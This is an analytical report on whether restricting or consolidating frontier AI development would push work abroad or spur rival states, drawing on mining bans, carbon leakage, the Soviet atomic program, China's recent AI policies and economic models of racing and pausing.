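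Some miners moved their machines. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of them crossing the border and local mining companies receiving many calls. By late December 2021 the global hashrate had almost returned to its pre-ban level, although part of the recovery came from new machines.

Other miners went underground. China's reported share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August but jumped to 22% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that miners were unlikely to have built so many hidden sites in a month. It suggests that many had kept mining throughout and used foreign internet connections to disguise their location. They also relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. If China had 38% of a network of about 194 exahashes a second before the ban, its capacity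 was about 74 exahashes a second. The 30 exahashes a second that reappeared in September would be about two-fifths of that.

The ban did reduce China's share of mining, but the government is still enforcing it. A crackdown in Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13% of capacity offline, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). Kazakhstan raised taxes on miners and pursued those who had not registered after the new arrivals strained its power grid.

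Mining is unusually easy to displace. The machines have no other use, so their owners had to move them, hide them or scrap them. Each machine works independently, so a hundred small sites are nearly as good as one large one. The network also pays out the same number of coins however many machines take part, so the ban automatically rewarded miners outside it. When 38% of the computing power disappeared, the remaining machines could earn about 60% more coins.

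Frontier developers have more reason to stay than cryptocurrency miners did when China banned mining. Their chips have legal uses, and their work needs large teams and fast connections between chips. Although they might still gain customers if a competitor had to stop, a ban on frontier AI should displace a smaller share of the work than China's ban did, provided companies can still earn money from existing models.

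Where displaced work goes matters as well as how much of it moves. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) cites two predictions of how a Chinese ban would affect global emissions from mining. Emissions would fall by 0.2% if the work spread among other countries in proportion to their existing shares of mining, but rise by 4.4% if miners went wherever they could earn the most. Displaced AI work could likewise do more harm if it went to the countries with the weakest safety rules.

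Climate policy faces the same problem, known as **carbon leakage**. When one country taxes emissions, factories elsewhere may produce and pollute more. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modeling studies found that leakage usually canceled between 5% and 25% of the reduction at home, with an average of 14%. With charges on carbon-intensive imports, the average fell to 6%. Studies of the European Union's carbon market have mostly found little or no actual leakage, partly because industries exposed to foreign competition received free permits.

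If 14% of restricted AI work moved abroad, the displaced work would have to be about seven times as dangerous as the original to cancel the whole benefit. This comparison with emissions may be too reassuring. AI work is easier to move than a steelworks, because a copy of a model can cross a border in hours. A single displaced team could also make a critical attempt, whereas a small rise in emissions does only a small amount of harm.

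**Research restrictions** have also pushed some work abroad. In the 1970s, US rules required scientists who worked with human genes to use laboratories with the strictest containment. In 1978 a Harvard team went to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. Contamination with rat DNA ruined the experiment. Genentech succeeded that year in California by using synthetic DNA that the rules did not cover. An AI rule that defined restricted work by its method or amount of compute could encourage similar workarounds.

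In 2001 the US government limited its funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared later publications with those in a similar field and found that American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years. Researchers at leading universities and those with foreign partners then drove a recovery. The policy did not restrict private funding, so an outright ban might have had a more lasting effect, but it might also have sent more scientists abroad.

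### Rules and jobs that follow researchers

MIRI's draft agreement would try to prevent displacement with "do-not-assist" duties that still apply when people move abroad. Members would forbid their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or otherwise supporting banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue this research would risk arrest. MIRI also suggests discouraging people with sensitive knowledge from traveling to non-member countries.

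Governments already use milder rules of this kind. Since October 2022, US citizens and residents have needed a license to support advanced chipmaking in China, and several equipment suppliers quickly withdrew American staff from Chinese factories. China has gone further in restricting its own researchers. In May 2026 it began requiring leading AI staff at private companies to get official approval before traveling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some had to hand their passports to their employers (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). Since July, China has also restricted sending technical staff or giving technical guidance abroad where this involves prohibited exports (the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*).

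Such duties work only if a government can reach the person or something the person values. A researcher who settled permanently in a country that refused extradition would have little to fear. A US law would be hard to apply to a Chinese citizen who went home. A ban on teaching and publishing would restrict much legitimate science and would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

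Suspicion can drive people away. After a series of US espionage investigations, many of which collapsed, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said in 2021 that they felt racially profiled by the government, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Strict travel rules could lead researchers to leave before the rules take effect.

MIRI also proposes funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. The leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. At $1 million a year each, employing all of them would cost $5 billion a year, and employing only the 500 most important would cost $500 million. Some already earn far more than $1 million a year, so the pay alone would not keep everyone. A program would also need a cutoff date for eligibility, or people might take up frontier research to be paid to stop.

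After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid for civilian research by former weapons scientists, hoping to keep them away from hostile states. Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about 20% would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less willing. The survey measured what scientists said they would consider, not what they did. Many of them were also badly paid. A few thousand dollars could make a real difference to a Russian physicist in the 1990s, whereas leading AI researchers might give up millions by accepting a safer job.

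## Does consolidation in one country speed up rival states' programs?

Consolidation could increase outside development even if no company or researcher moved abroad, because a foreign government that saw the United States merge its frontier developers might expand its own program. No government has carried out such a merger, so nobody has observed this reaction. The closest evidence comes from the Soviet atomic program and from China's responses to weaker American measures. Rivals seem to react strongly to proof that a technology works and to losing access to it. It is much less clear how they would react to a merger alone.

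### The security dilemma

One state's attempt to make itself safer can make another feel less safe. If the other state then builds up its own forces, both may end up in more danger even though neither wanted a conflict. The political scientist John Herz named this the **security dilemma** in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defense and when states can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions may hold for frontier AI. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and a rival can't tell from satellite images which use the owner intends.

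A US national project could push China to speed up its own program. Chinese leaders would probably conclude that the US government considered frontier AI decisive, since it rarely takes over the country's most valuable companies. The project could pool the chips that competing companies now use separately. If it kept its best models for American use, other countries would have to build their own or do without. Chinese officials and scientists who wanted a larger program would have a new argument for one.

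Consolidation could also ease the race. A longer lead would give the United States more room to slow down, and might persuade a rival that catching up wasn't worth the effort. Better secrecy would leave rivals less to copy. A large government project might also work slowly, giving others less reason to hurry. Beijing would be negotiating with a government that directly controlled all US frontier training, instead of one that first had to bind several private companies.

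### Would a single Western project have a longer lead?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, find it unclear how a single Western project would affect the race with China. They reason that a country that is far ahead has less reason to rush, so faster American development now could mean less racing later. This reasoning works best if the first country to succeed wins nearly everything, and if governments act rationally and know how far ahead they are.

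Pooling compute should lengthen the lead, but China could do the same. As an invented example, suppose that each country has three equally large developers and that the American ones are five months ahead. Merging the American developers would triple the compute available for one training run. On the trends described earlier, frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms are worth another factor of three, which makes 15-fold growth in total. A tripling is therefore worth:

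12 months × log 3 / log 15 ≈ 5 months

The US lead would grow from five months to ten. If China then merged its own three developers, the lead would return to five months, and both countries would reach dangerous capabilities about five months sooner.

The merged project might also be less efficient, as Hadshar and Davidson expect more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. In the example, if the American project progressed 20% more slowly than separate companies would have, it would lose its five-month gain in about two years. China might also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or put more effort into stealing its models. And if Washington had justified the merger as a way to beat China, a president might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead.

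Their best guess, which they hold with little confidence, is that racing between the two countries would intensify. They say this could be wrong if China doesn't have enough compute to speed up as much as the United States did, or if the American merger goes surprisingly smoothly.

Some critics think this analysis undervalues delay, because they expect centralization to slow AI progress a great deal and leave more time to make the technology safe. One of them compares it to nuclear fusion, where many small projects learned quickly in the 1960s until governments put most of their money into a single expensive design. Fusion may instead have stalled for lack of better magnets and materials. The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample to the claim that centralization slows progress, because it expanded a very small effort rather than merging large competitors. Hadshar and Davidson's side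 accepted that delay could be a benefit but didn't favor bureaucracy as a way to get it, since bureaucracy would also make safety work less competent.

Another reply is that a merger would reduce the number of critical attempts even if China copied it. If the four outsiders in the earlier example were all Chinese companies, and Beijing merged them in response to the American project, the total risk would fall from 20% to 7%, as in that example. Even a hurried Chinese project would lower the total risk as long as its own risk stayed below about 18.5%. Imitation would therefore be less dangerous than Beijing keeping all four companies and telling each to go faster.

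### How the Soviet Union reacted to the Manhattan Project

The Soviet atomic program is a well-documented case of a state reacting to a rival's national project. The table combines an account from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, with one from a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's study of the program.

| Date | What the Soviet government learned | What it did |
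|---|---|---|
| 1941–1942 | A spy passed on a British report that a bomb was feasible | Authorized a limited program in September 1942 |
| 1944 | Spies reported on the American project | Put Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge that December |
| August 1945 | US bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Created a Special Committee for an all-out effort on August 20 |

How the Americans organized their work probably had little to do with the Soviet decision to start. The British report reached Moscow in 1941, before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. For the next three years the Soviet Union knew a large rival program existed and still kept its own small. It was fighting Germany and could not afford to spend heavily on a weapon that might not work.

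The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and two weeks later the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) gave Beria's Special Committee authority over all work on atomic energy from uranium. The bomb was not the only change, since Germany's defeat in May had already freed some resources. But Stalin created the committee before the war was completely over, when Japan had not yet signed its surrender and he was still considering an invasion of Hokkaido.

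Espionage gave the Soviet leadership a reason to start a bomb program and later helped speed it up. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists copied its design for their first test. By their own account, the uranium they seized in Germany and nearby countries saved them at least a year. American secrecy was itself a clue, because the missing journal articles had led Flyorov to suspect a bomb project.

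The first Soviet test took place on August 29, 1949, four years after the Special Committee began work. That summer the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The United States had overestimated its lead by about four years, which matters for Hadshar and Davidson's argument because a government can't safely use up a lead that it has misjudged. President Truman responded in turn in January 1950, ordering work on the hydrogen bomb to continue largely because of the Soviet test.

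Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, draws a similar lesson for AI. If the United States reached human-level AI a year before China, Beijing would learn that it was possible, would know or could steal much of the method, and would have an urgent reason to catch up. Gwern challenges supporters of a race to explain what they would do with that year. They could use it to make their systems safe, but that would require slowing down while a rival is speeding up.

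China is unlikely to wait as long as Stalin did to speed up its program. American companies announce most of their best models, so Beijing sees steady proof that the technology works. A secret national project would hide some of that proof, but it would also give Chinese intelligence more reason to look for it.

### How China has responded to US policy

**Chip controls** have produced the clearest reactions. Two months after the first controls in October 2022, China complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the US chipmaker Micron and began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. That year it also created a Communist Party commission to direct science and technology. In May 2024 it set up a third state fund for the chip industry with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion),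 roughly as much as the first two funds combined. But the first fund dates from 2014, so the controls may have enlarged an existing policy more than they created a new one.

*A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a much bigger plan, a national network of data centers that would cost $295 billion and run mostly on Chinese chips. Earlier that spring, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* had argued that Beijing was not seriously pursuing human-level AI, partly because it had made no concerted move to centralize compute. The new plan weakens that argument somewhat. But a national network could serve many companies and laboratories, and its reliance on domestic chips suggests that Beijing is responding more to chip controls than to any American AI project.

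The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is at least as good as people at every mental task. The program would have given leading AI, cloud and data-center companies long-term contracts and priority for their supplies under defense rules, but it would not have merged the companies.

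In the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024) criticized the commission's report and quoted an American academic who thought it made Washington look defensive. The article was mostly about trade and mentioned no Chinese program in reply. This is weak evidence that China would not respond to a real national project with one of its own, because the commission can only advise Congress.

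President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It connects government supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), places it in a "race for global technology dominance," and the administration compares it to the Manhattan Project. In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), Li Yan, who works at a state think tank in Beijing, considered the order clearly aimed at China but dismissed the Manhattan Project comparison as little more than a political rallying point.

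China was investing in AI-driven science before the order. *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026) reports that China opened its first institute for the field in 2021 and started a national initiative in March 2023. China also launched its national supercomputing network in 2023. One month after the order, it launched an AI system that can plan and run scientific research on that network. The timing looks like a reaction, and The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presented the system as a rival to Genesis. The Star also described Genesis as Washington's answer to "AI+," a Chinese program from August 2025, so each country can point to an earlier program in the other.

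Genesis also consolidates very little frontier AI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain competitors. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose Genesis's first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). The Chinese commentary nevertheless called Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI age.

New AI capabilities seem to have worried Beijing more than either program did. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing Mythos or the more widely sold Fable. It later lifted the limits on Fable but allowed only some trusted American organizations to use Mythos.

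Two people familiar with Chinese authorities' discussions told Reuters that the authorities feared Washington might use Mythos against China (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The founder of the Chinese security company 360 argued publicly that China needed its own Mythos. By October, concern about such models had prompted Chinese companies to try to build equivalents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This resembles the Soviet reaction to Hiroshima, although it followed the work of one private company rather than a national project.

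### How closely Beijing directs its laboratories

China has become more protective of its AI companies without merging them. In June and July 2026, its commerce ministry and state planning agency met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security crimes and restricting who could invest in start-ups. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that such limits would mirror Washington's recent steps.

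On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, AI agents and computing clusters. The rules would cover running a restricted model on foreign servers but not selling access to it over the internet. They would exempt technology already in the public domain. Companies had to begin registering certain transfers immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

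These measures give the state more control over what leaves the country, but they don't require companies to pool their chips or pursue one goal. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism." Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes brutal competition among Chinese developers. According to Transformer, the AI+ plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI.

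This leaves Beijing plenty of room to react. It could merge its leading companies, give one of them most of the country's best chips or make AGI an official goal. The fastest response would be to concentrate the chips China already has, because a political decision would not immediately produce more.

### Does any of this isolate a reaction to consolidation?

None of these episodes shows whether consolidation in one country speeds up rival states' programs. The 2024 proposal never became a program, Genesis funds science projects, and the alarm over Mythos was about both a new capability and a ban on foreign access. Chip controls limit what China can buy, so Beijing would have reason to expand its chip industry no matter how many developers the United States had.

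A better test would be an actual merger of AI developers during a period with no new chip controls or major AI advances. Researchers could compare Chinese budgets and reorganizations before and after the merger to see whether Beijing had changed course, and officials' records might show why. Such a case is unlikely, because a government would probably merge its developers just after a frightening advance and tighten export controls at the same time.

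The available evidence suggests a merger would probably speed up China's program somewhat, mainly by withholding more technology from China and giving supporters of a Chinese project a better argument. Nobody can yet estimate by how much. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet determined to race. If they are right, provoking it would do more harm, because a country already racing at full speed could do little more.

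### Would a project meant to slow down look less threatening?

A project that pooled American chips to slow AI development would look to the Chinese government much like an attempt to win the race. The US government could show the difference by accepting limits that a racing project would refuse. For example, it could cap the project's training runs or let Chinese inspectors count its chips. A promise alone would be less convincing because the project could break it in secret.

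Rival states would find the allied project Forethought proposes especially hard to interpret, because it would first train larger models than anyone else and pause only later. Before the pause, they would see only the acceleration.

The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan in July 2025 by describing a race for "global dominance." Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month said this language made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it supports the idea that American statements can also strengthen opponents of such rules in China.

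In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union did not trust the offer and wanted the bombs destroyed first, since the American plan would have left the United States with a monopoly while inspectors entered Soviet territory. The US Navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations. China could raise the same objection to an American AI project that stopped at its current lead and asked China to stop behind it.

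In September 2026, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington could use them to explain a merger before announcing it, although Beijing would have little reason to believe an explanation it couldn't check.

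## What happens to global risk when the leader slows and a rival does not?

A consolidated US project could use part of its lead to slow down. Its own systems would probably become less dangerous, but a rival that kept racing would narrow the gap and add dangers of its own. The economist Li Gan published two models in November 2026 that quantify this trade-off. One, the model of racing companies discussed earlier, covers a single country. The other, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a foreign rival. The inputs describe a hypothetical scenario rather than estimate real capabilities or risks, so the results are useful mainly for comparing policies and seeing which assumptions matter.

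### How the models calculate risk

Both models cover a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can do all the engineering in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. An index of capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed, companies use 50% of their compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers.

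Total compute doubles every six months, whatever the companies use it for. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute spent on capability research, so a company needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast. Better models also make research ten times as productive over the whole period. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the index takes the last three months.

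Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger at every later level of capability. The monthly rate of catastrophe, or hazard, is:

hazard = (danger of holding the current systems + danger per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

A year of safety research at the 5% level adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts all later hazards to 36% of what they would have been. The monthly hazards sum to *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Gan assumes three-quarters of this hazard comes from the second half of the index.

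In this setup, slowing down lets companies learn more about safety before they reach each level, but it also means they spend more months there. With Gan's inputs, the first effect usually outweighs the second. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down would only add months of exposure.

The 75% and 18-month figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The proposal offers both figures only "for the sake of example." It also includes a guess that a legal cap on risk could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan sets the growth rate of safety knowledge by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction.

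With no foreign rival, a rule binding all three racing companies would lower the risk from 75% to 6%. The rule, which Gan chooses to maximize the companies' joint payoff, would cut capability research from 50% of compute to 0.06% and lengthen the takeoff to 69 months. If the rule could add no more than 12 months to the takeoff, it could lower the risk only to 47%.

Companies acting separately would not choose this pace. In the model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces *H* by at least 0.083, while the three companies together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. The racing company's threshold is higher because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and because going faster improves its odds of winning the market.

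Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But publication would also help foreign rivals, which the single-country model leaves out.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In the two-country model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. In the simplest version, its monthly progress is:

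follower's progress = *a* + δ × *G*

Here *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion covers everything the follower gets from the leader, including published methods, stolen secrets and distillation.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G* each month. Diffusion slows down as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn, but the follower's own research does not. Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is:

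*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Solving for *t* gives the catch-up time:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was advancing at *a* + δ*G*₀, so the leader's lead in months was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives:

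catch-up time / lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

Without diffusion the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. The more the follower depends on the leader, the longer the lead lasts.

AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion would then supply 80% of the follower's progress when the halt began. The follower would close 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the end it would be advancing at a fifth of its speed when the halt began.

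In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Nobody has measured either number; both follow from the guess of a year, and the result is sensitive to that guess. A five-month lead that lasted six months, close to what Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025, would imply that diffusion supplies only 31% of the initial progress.

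A leader that slows down without stopping may never lose its lead. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap moves toward (ν − *a*)/δ, which is positive as long as the leader is faster than the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, that research is only 13% as fast as the leader's full-speed research at the same capability and date. Because speed depends on the square root of compute, the leader could stay ahead with just 0.86% of its compute in capability research:

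50% × 0.131² ≈ 0.86%

The 0.06% that was best without a rival is well below this, and the follower would overtake after about 13.6 months.

### What the leader can gain by slowing down

Gan next assumes that a follower six months behind races at full speed and builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. He also assumes that the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger from both. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe anywhere, and how much of it comes from each country. The last column shows the result if the first arrival doesn't end the danger. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

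| Leader's policy | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 2.5% research, 5% safety | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.85% research, 5% safety | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 50% research, 25% safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
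| 12-month pause, all compute for customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

In a full-speed race, the follower adds relatively little danger because the leader finishes before the follower spends much time at the most dangerous levels. As the leader slows, the risk from the leader falls but the risk from the follower rises. With safety research fixed at 5% of compute, Gan finds that 2.5% is the best constant research share that keeps the lead, and it brings global risk down to 57%. Slowing further to 0.85% cuts the leader's contribution from 24 percentage points to 13 but raises the follower's from 33 to 59.

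Global risk is 41% if the leader puts 25% of its compute into safety and 5% into capability research. If it instead raises safety to 25% but keeps racing, taking the extra compute from serving customers, global risk is 57%, the same as under the best constant slowdown. A consolidated project could therefore reduce risk considerably without slowing down, if safety research works as well as Gan assumes.

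The effect of a pause also depends on how the leader uses its research compute. A 12-month pause lowers the risk to 29% if the leader moves that compute into safety research, but only to 71% if it stops both safety and capabilities research and uses the compute to serve customers. By Gan's formula, safety knowledge grows about four times as fast in the first case. Twelve months is also the longest pause that keeps the leader ahead. The leader restarts with almost no lead, so a small error about the follower's progress or a short delay in restarting could put the follower in front.

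### Why a cap on risk can raise it

The last two policies in the table come from the AI Futures Project's list of proposals. Under a **risk ceiling**, a government caps the monthly risk that each company may create. Under a **model lag**, companies may use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. If there were no follower, the risk ceiling Gan tests would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the model lag he tests would lower it to 68%.

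Both rules raise global risk above its level in a race when there is a follower. They slow the leader mostly late in the takeoff, when its systems are dangerous and its research is fastest. The follower can then catch up near the top of the index, and two countries develop highly dangerous systems at the same time, one of them with much less safety knowledge. A constant limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, including the early stages when the hazard is lower.

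The AI Futures Project concludes nearly the opposite and wants to save most of the slowing for late in the takeoff. It argues that a month of slowing is worth more then, partly because the most capable models could help with safety research. Gan's calibration leaves out this benefit because it assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability.

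Gan's risk ceiling is also narrower than the one the AI Futures Project has in mind, because it can only slow development and move compute into safety. A real ceiling might also lead companies to choose safer designs or withdraw a model they had caught misbehaving. The 97% result therefore shows that late slowing can backfire when a rival is close behind, but not that every cap on risk would. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this point, saying that time at lower capability levels might be better if companies can't protect their models from theft and distillation.

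Slowing late looks better if capable models make safety research much more productive, but worse if outsiders can copy those models quickly. Both could be true at once, and Gan's model can't show which would matter more.

### Does the first success end the danger?

Gan's main results depend on the large assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the follower continues its own takeoff after the leader has finished, and the risk from a full-speed race is 99%. The result is then closer to the independent-attempts formula.

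Even a pause by both countries may not help much if the first arrival does not end the danger. After a 24-month mutual pause with safety research, global risk is 79% in that case, compared with 7% if the first arrival does end the danger. During the pause, the leader learns enough about safety to finish its own takeoff fairly safely, but the follower learns at half the rate and still has the most dangerous stages ahead.

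Which policy looks best also depends on whether the first arrival ends the danger. If it does, the best policy in the table is the 12-month safety pause. If it does not, the pause leaves a 94% risk, only five points below a full-speed race, and the slowest policy is best, with a 72% risk. A slow leader gives the follower less to learn from, so the follower also slows down and has more time for its own safety research. A government that doubted its ability to protect the world from a second project would have less reason to finish first and more reason to slow both countries.

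The leader would also have more reason to share safety research. In the calculation, the risk is 94% if the follower's takeoff runs to completion after the 12-month pause. It falls to 62% if the follower does safety research as productively as the leader, and to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the research would reveal how to build more capable models, which would make sharing harder in practice.

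### What slowing the follower buys

The leader could also try to lengthen the catch-up time. Chip controls would mainly slow the follower's own research, and better security would mainly reduce diffusion. Gan compares three such changes, each from the same six-month lead, and lets the leader pause for as long as it can stay ahead.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Global risk after the longest safe pause |
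|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Speed of its own research cut by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

"Safe" here means only that the leader keeps its lead. Halving diffusion has the largest effect, lowering risk by about 11 points. About four of those points come from the follower's slower progress during a 12-month pause, and the other seven from the leader being able to pause for longer.

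Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of security or chip controls, so this doesn't prove that security is the better investment. When the catch-up time is twice the lead, small changes in either are equally useful, and a 10% cut in diffusion or in the rival's own research adds about 0.6 months. The calculation may also understate the value of cutting diffusion early. In the constant-speed version, halving δ doubles the long-run gap between the two countries, so a leader that improved its security years before a pause could begin the pause with a longer lead.

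Diffusion may also be less smooth than the model assumes. A thief who copied the leader's weights would close the whole gap at once. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from being able to stop a determined state, so racing ahead could give China better models to steal. If the United States slowed down while it improved security, its lead at the most dangerous levels might even grow.

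In a race between two countries, restricting the follower's chips might delay its project but leave it less careful, a possible side effect that Gan leaves out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make development safer because firms also spend more on safety. Applying this result to chip controls extends their model, which concerns firms rather than states.

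### How much the inputs matter

Gan also tries a takeoff that lasts 36 months instead of 18. Global risk in a race rises from 80% to 87%, and the best unilateral pause leaves a 49% risk instead of 29%. That pause starts about 15 months into the takeoff. The slower takeoff gives the follower more time to develop dangerous systems before the leader finishes.

A lower starting risk limits how much risk any policy can remove. If a single country's full-speed takeoff carried a 25% risk, the two-country race would carry 28%. Without a rival, coordinating three companies would remove 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The direction of these effects is the same, but a government would have a weaker case for accepting years of delay.

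The number of followers may matter even more. Gan's model has one follower, while the United States faces at least three strong Chinese companies. Suppose the 12-month safety pause had three equally dangerous followers instead of one, each with an independent hazard. If the hazard is divided between leader and follower in the proportions shown in the table, the total risk would rise from 29% to roughly 44%. The pause would still be much better than a race, but more of the remaining risk would come from outside the United States.

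### Would the rival really keep racing?

In Gan's model, the follower races along a fixed path whatever the leader does. This is a useful worst case for some purposes, but a real rival could slow down too. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work. Firms that race at an expected loss do so because a catastrophe would hurt them whether they took part or not. If their rivals become less likely to cause one, these firms have more to lose by being reckless.

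*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance at full speed until they choose to stop for good. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, as if disaster were waiting at some unknown level of capability, so a follower adds no danger until it passes the leader. If this is right, a leader's pause brings no new danger until the follower catches up. In Gan's model, the follower is dangerous from the start of its own takeoff.

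The firms in this model weigh the extra profit from progress against the chance of losing everything. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of disaster, the firm would want to stop, provided its rival also stopped. If each firm can see perfectly what the other is doing, one firm's decision to stop leads the other to stop too, and the race ends at a definite point. Earlier in the race, when progress brings more profit than risk, a firm continues even if its rival has stopped.

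Cooperation becomes much harder when each firm learns only slowly what the other has done. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the firms have too little trust that their rival is rational enough to stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. They suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China, although states care about more than profit.

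*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. In one equilibrium, two evenly matched firms both pause if their systems are only slightly too advanced for the available safety methods, but race if they are far too advanced. A leader that waits too long to slow down might therefore find that its rival no longer has a reason to join in.

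The size of the lead also affects how careful each country is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend the race model of Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck, so the better competitor doesn't always win. In a race between two states, each one's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance (capability minus safety) and on *m*, a measure of how decisive a small lead is:

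chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

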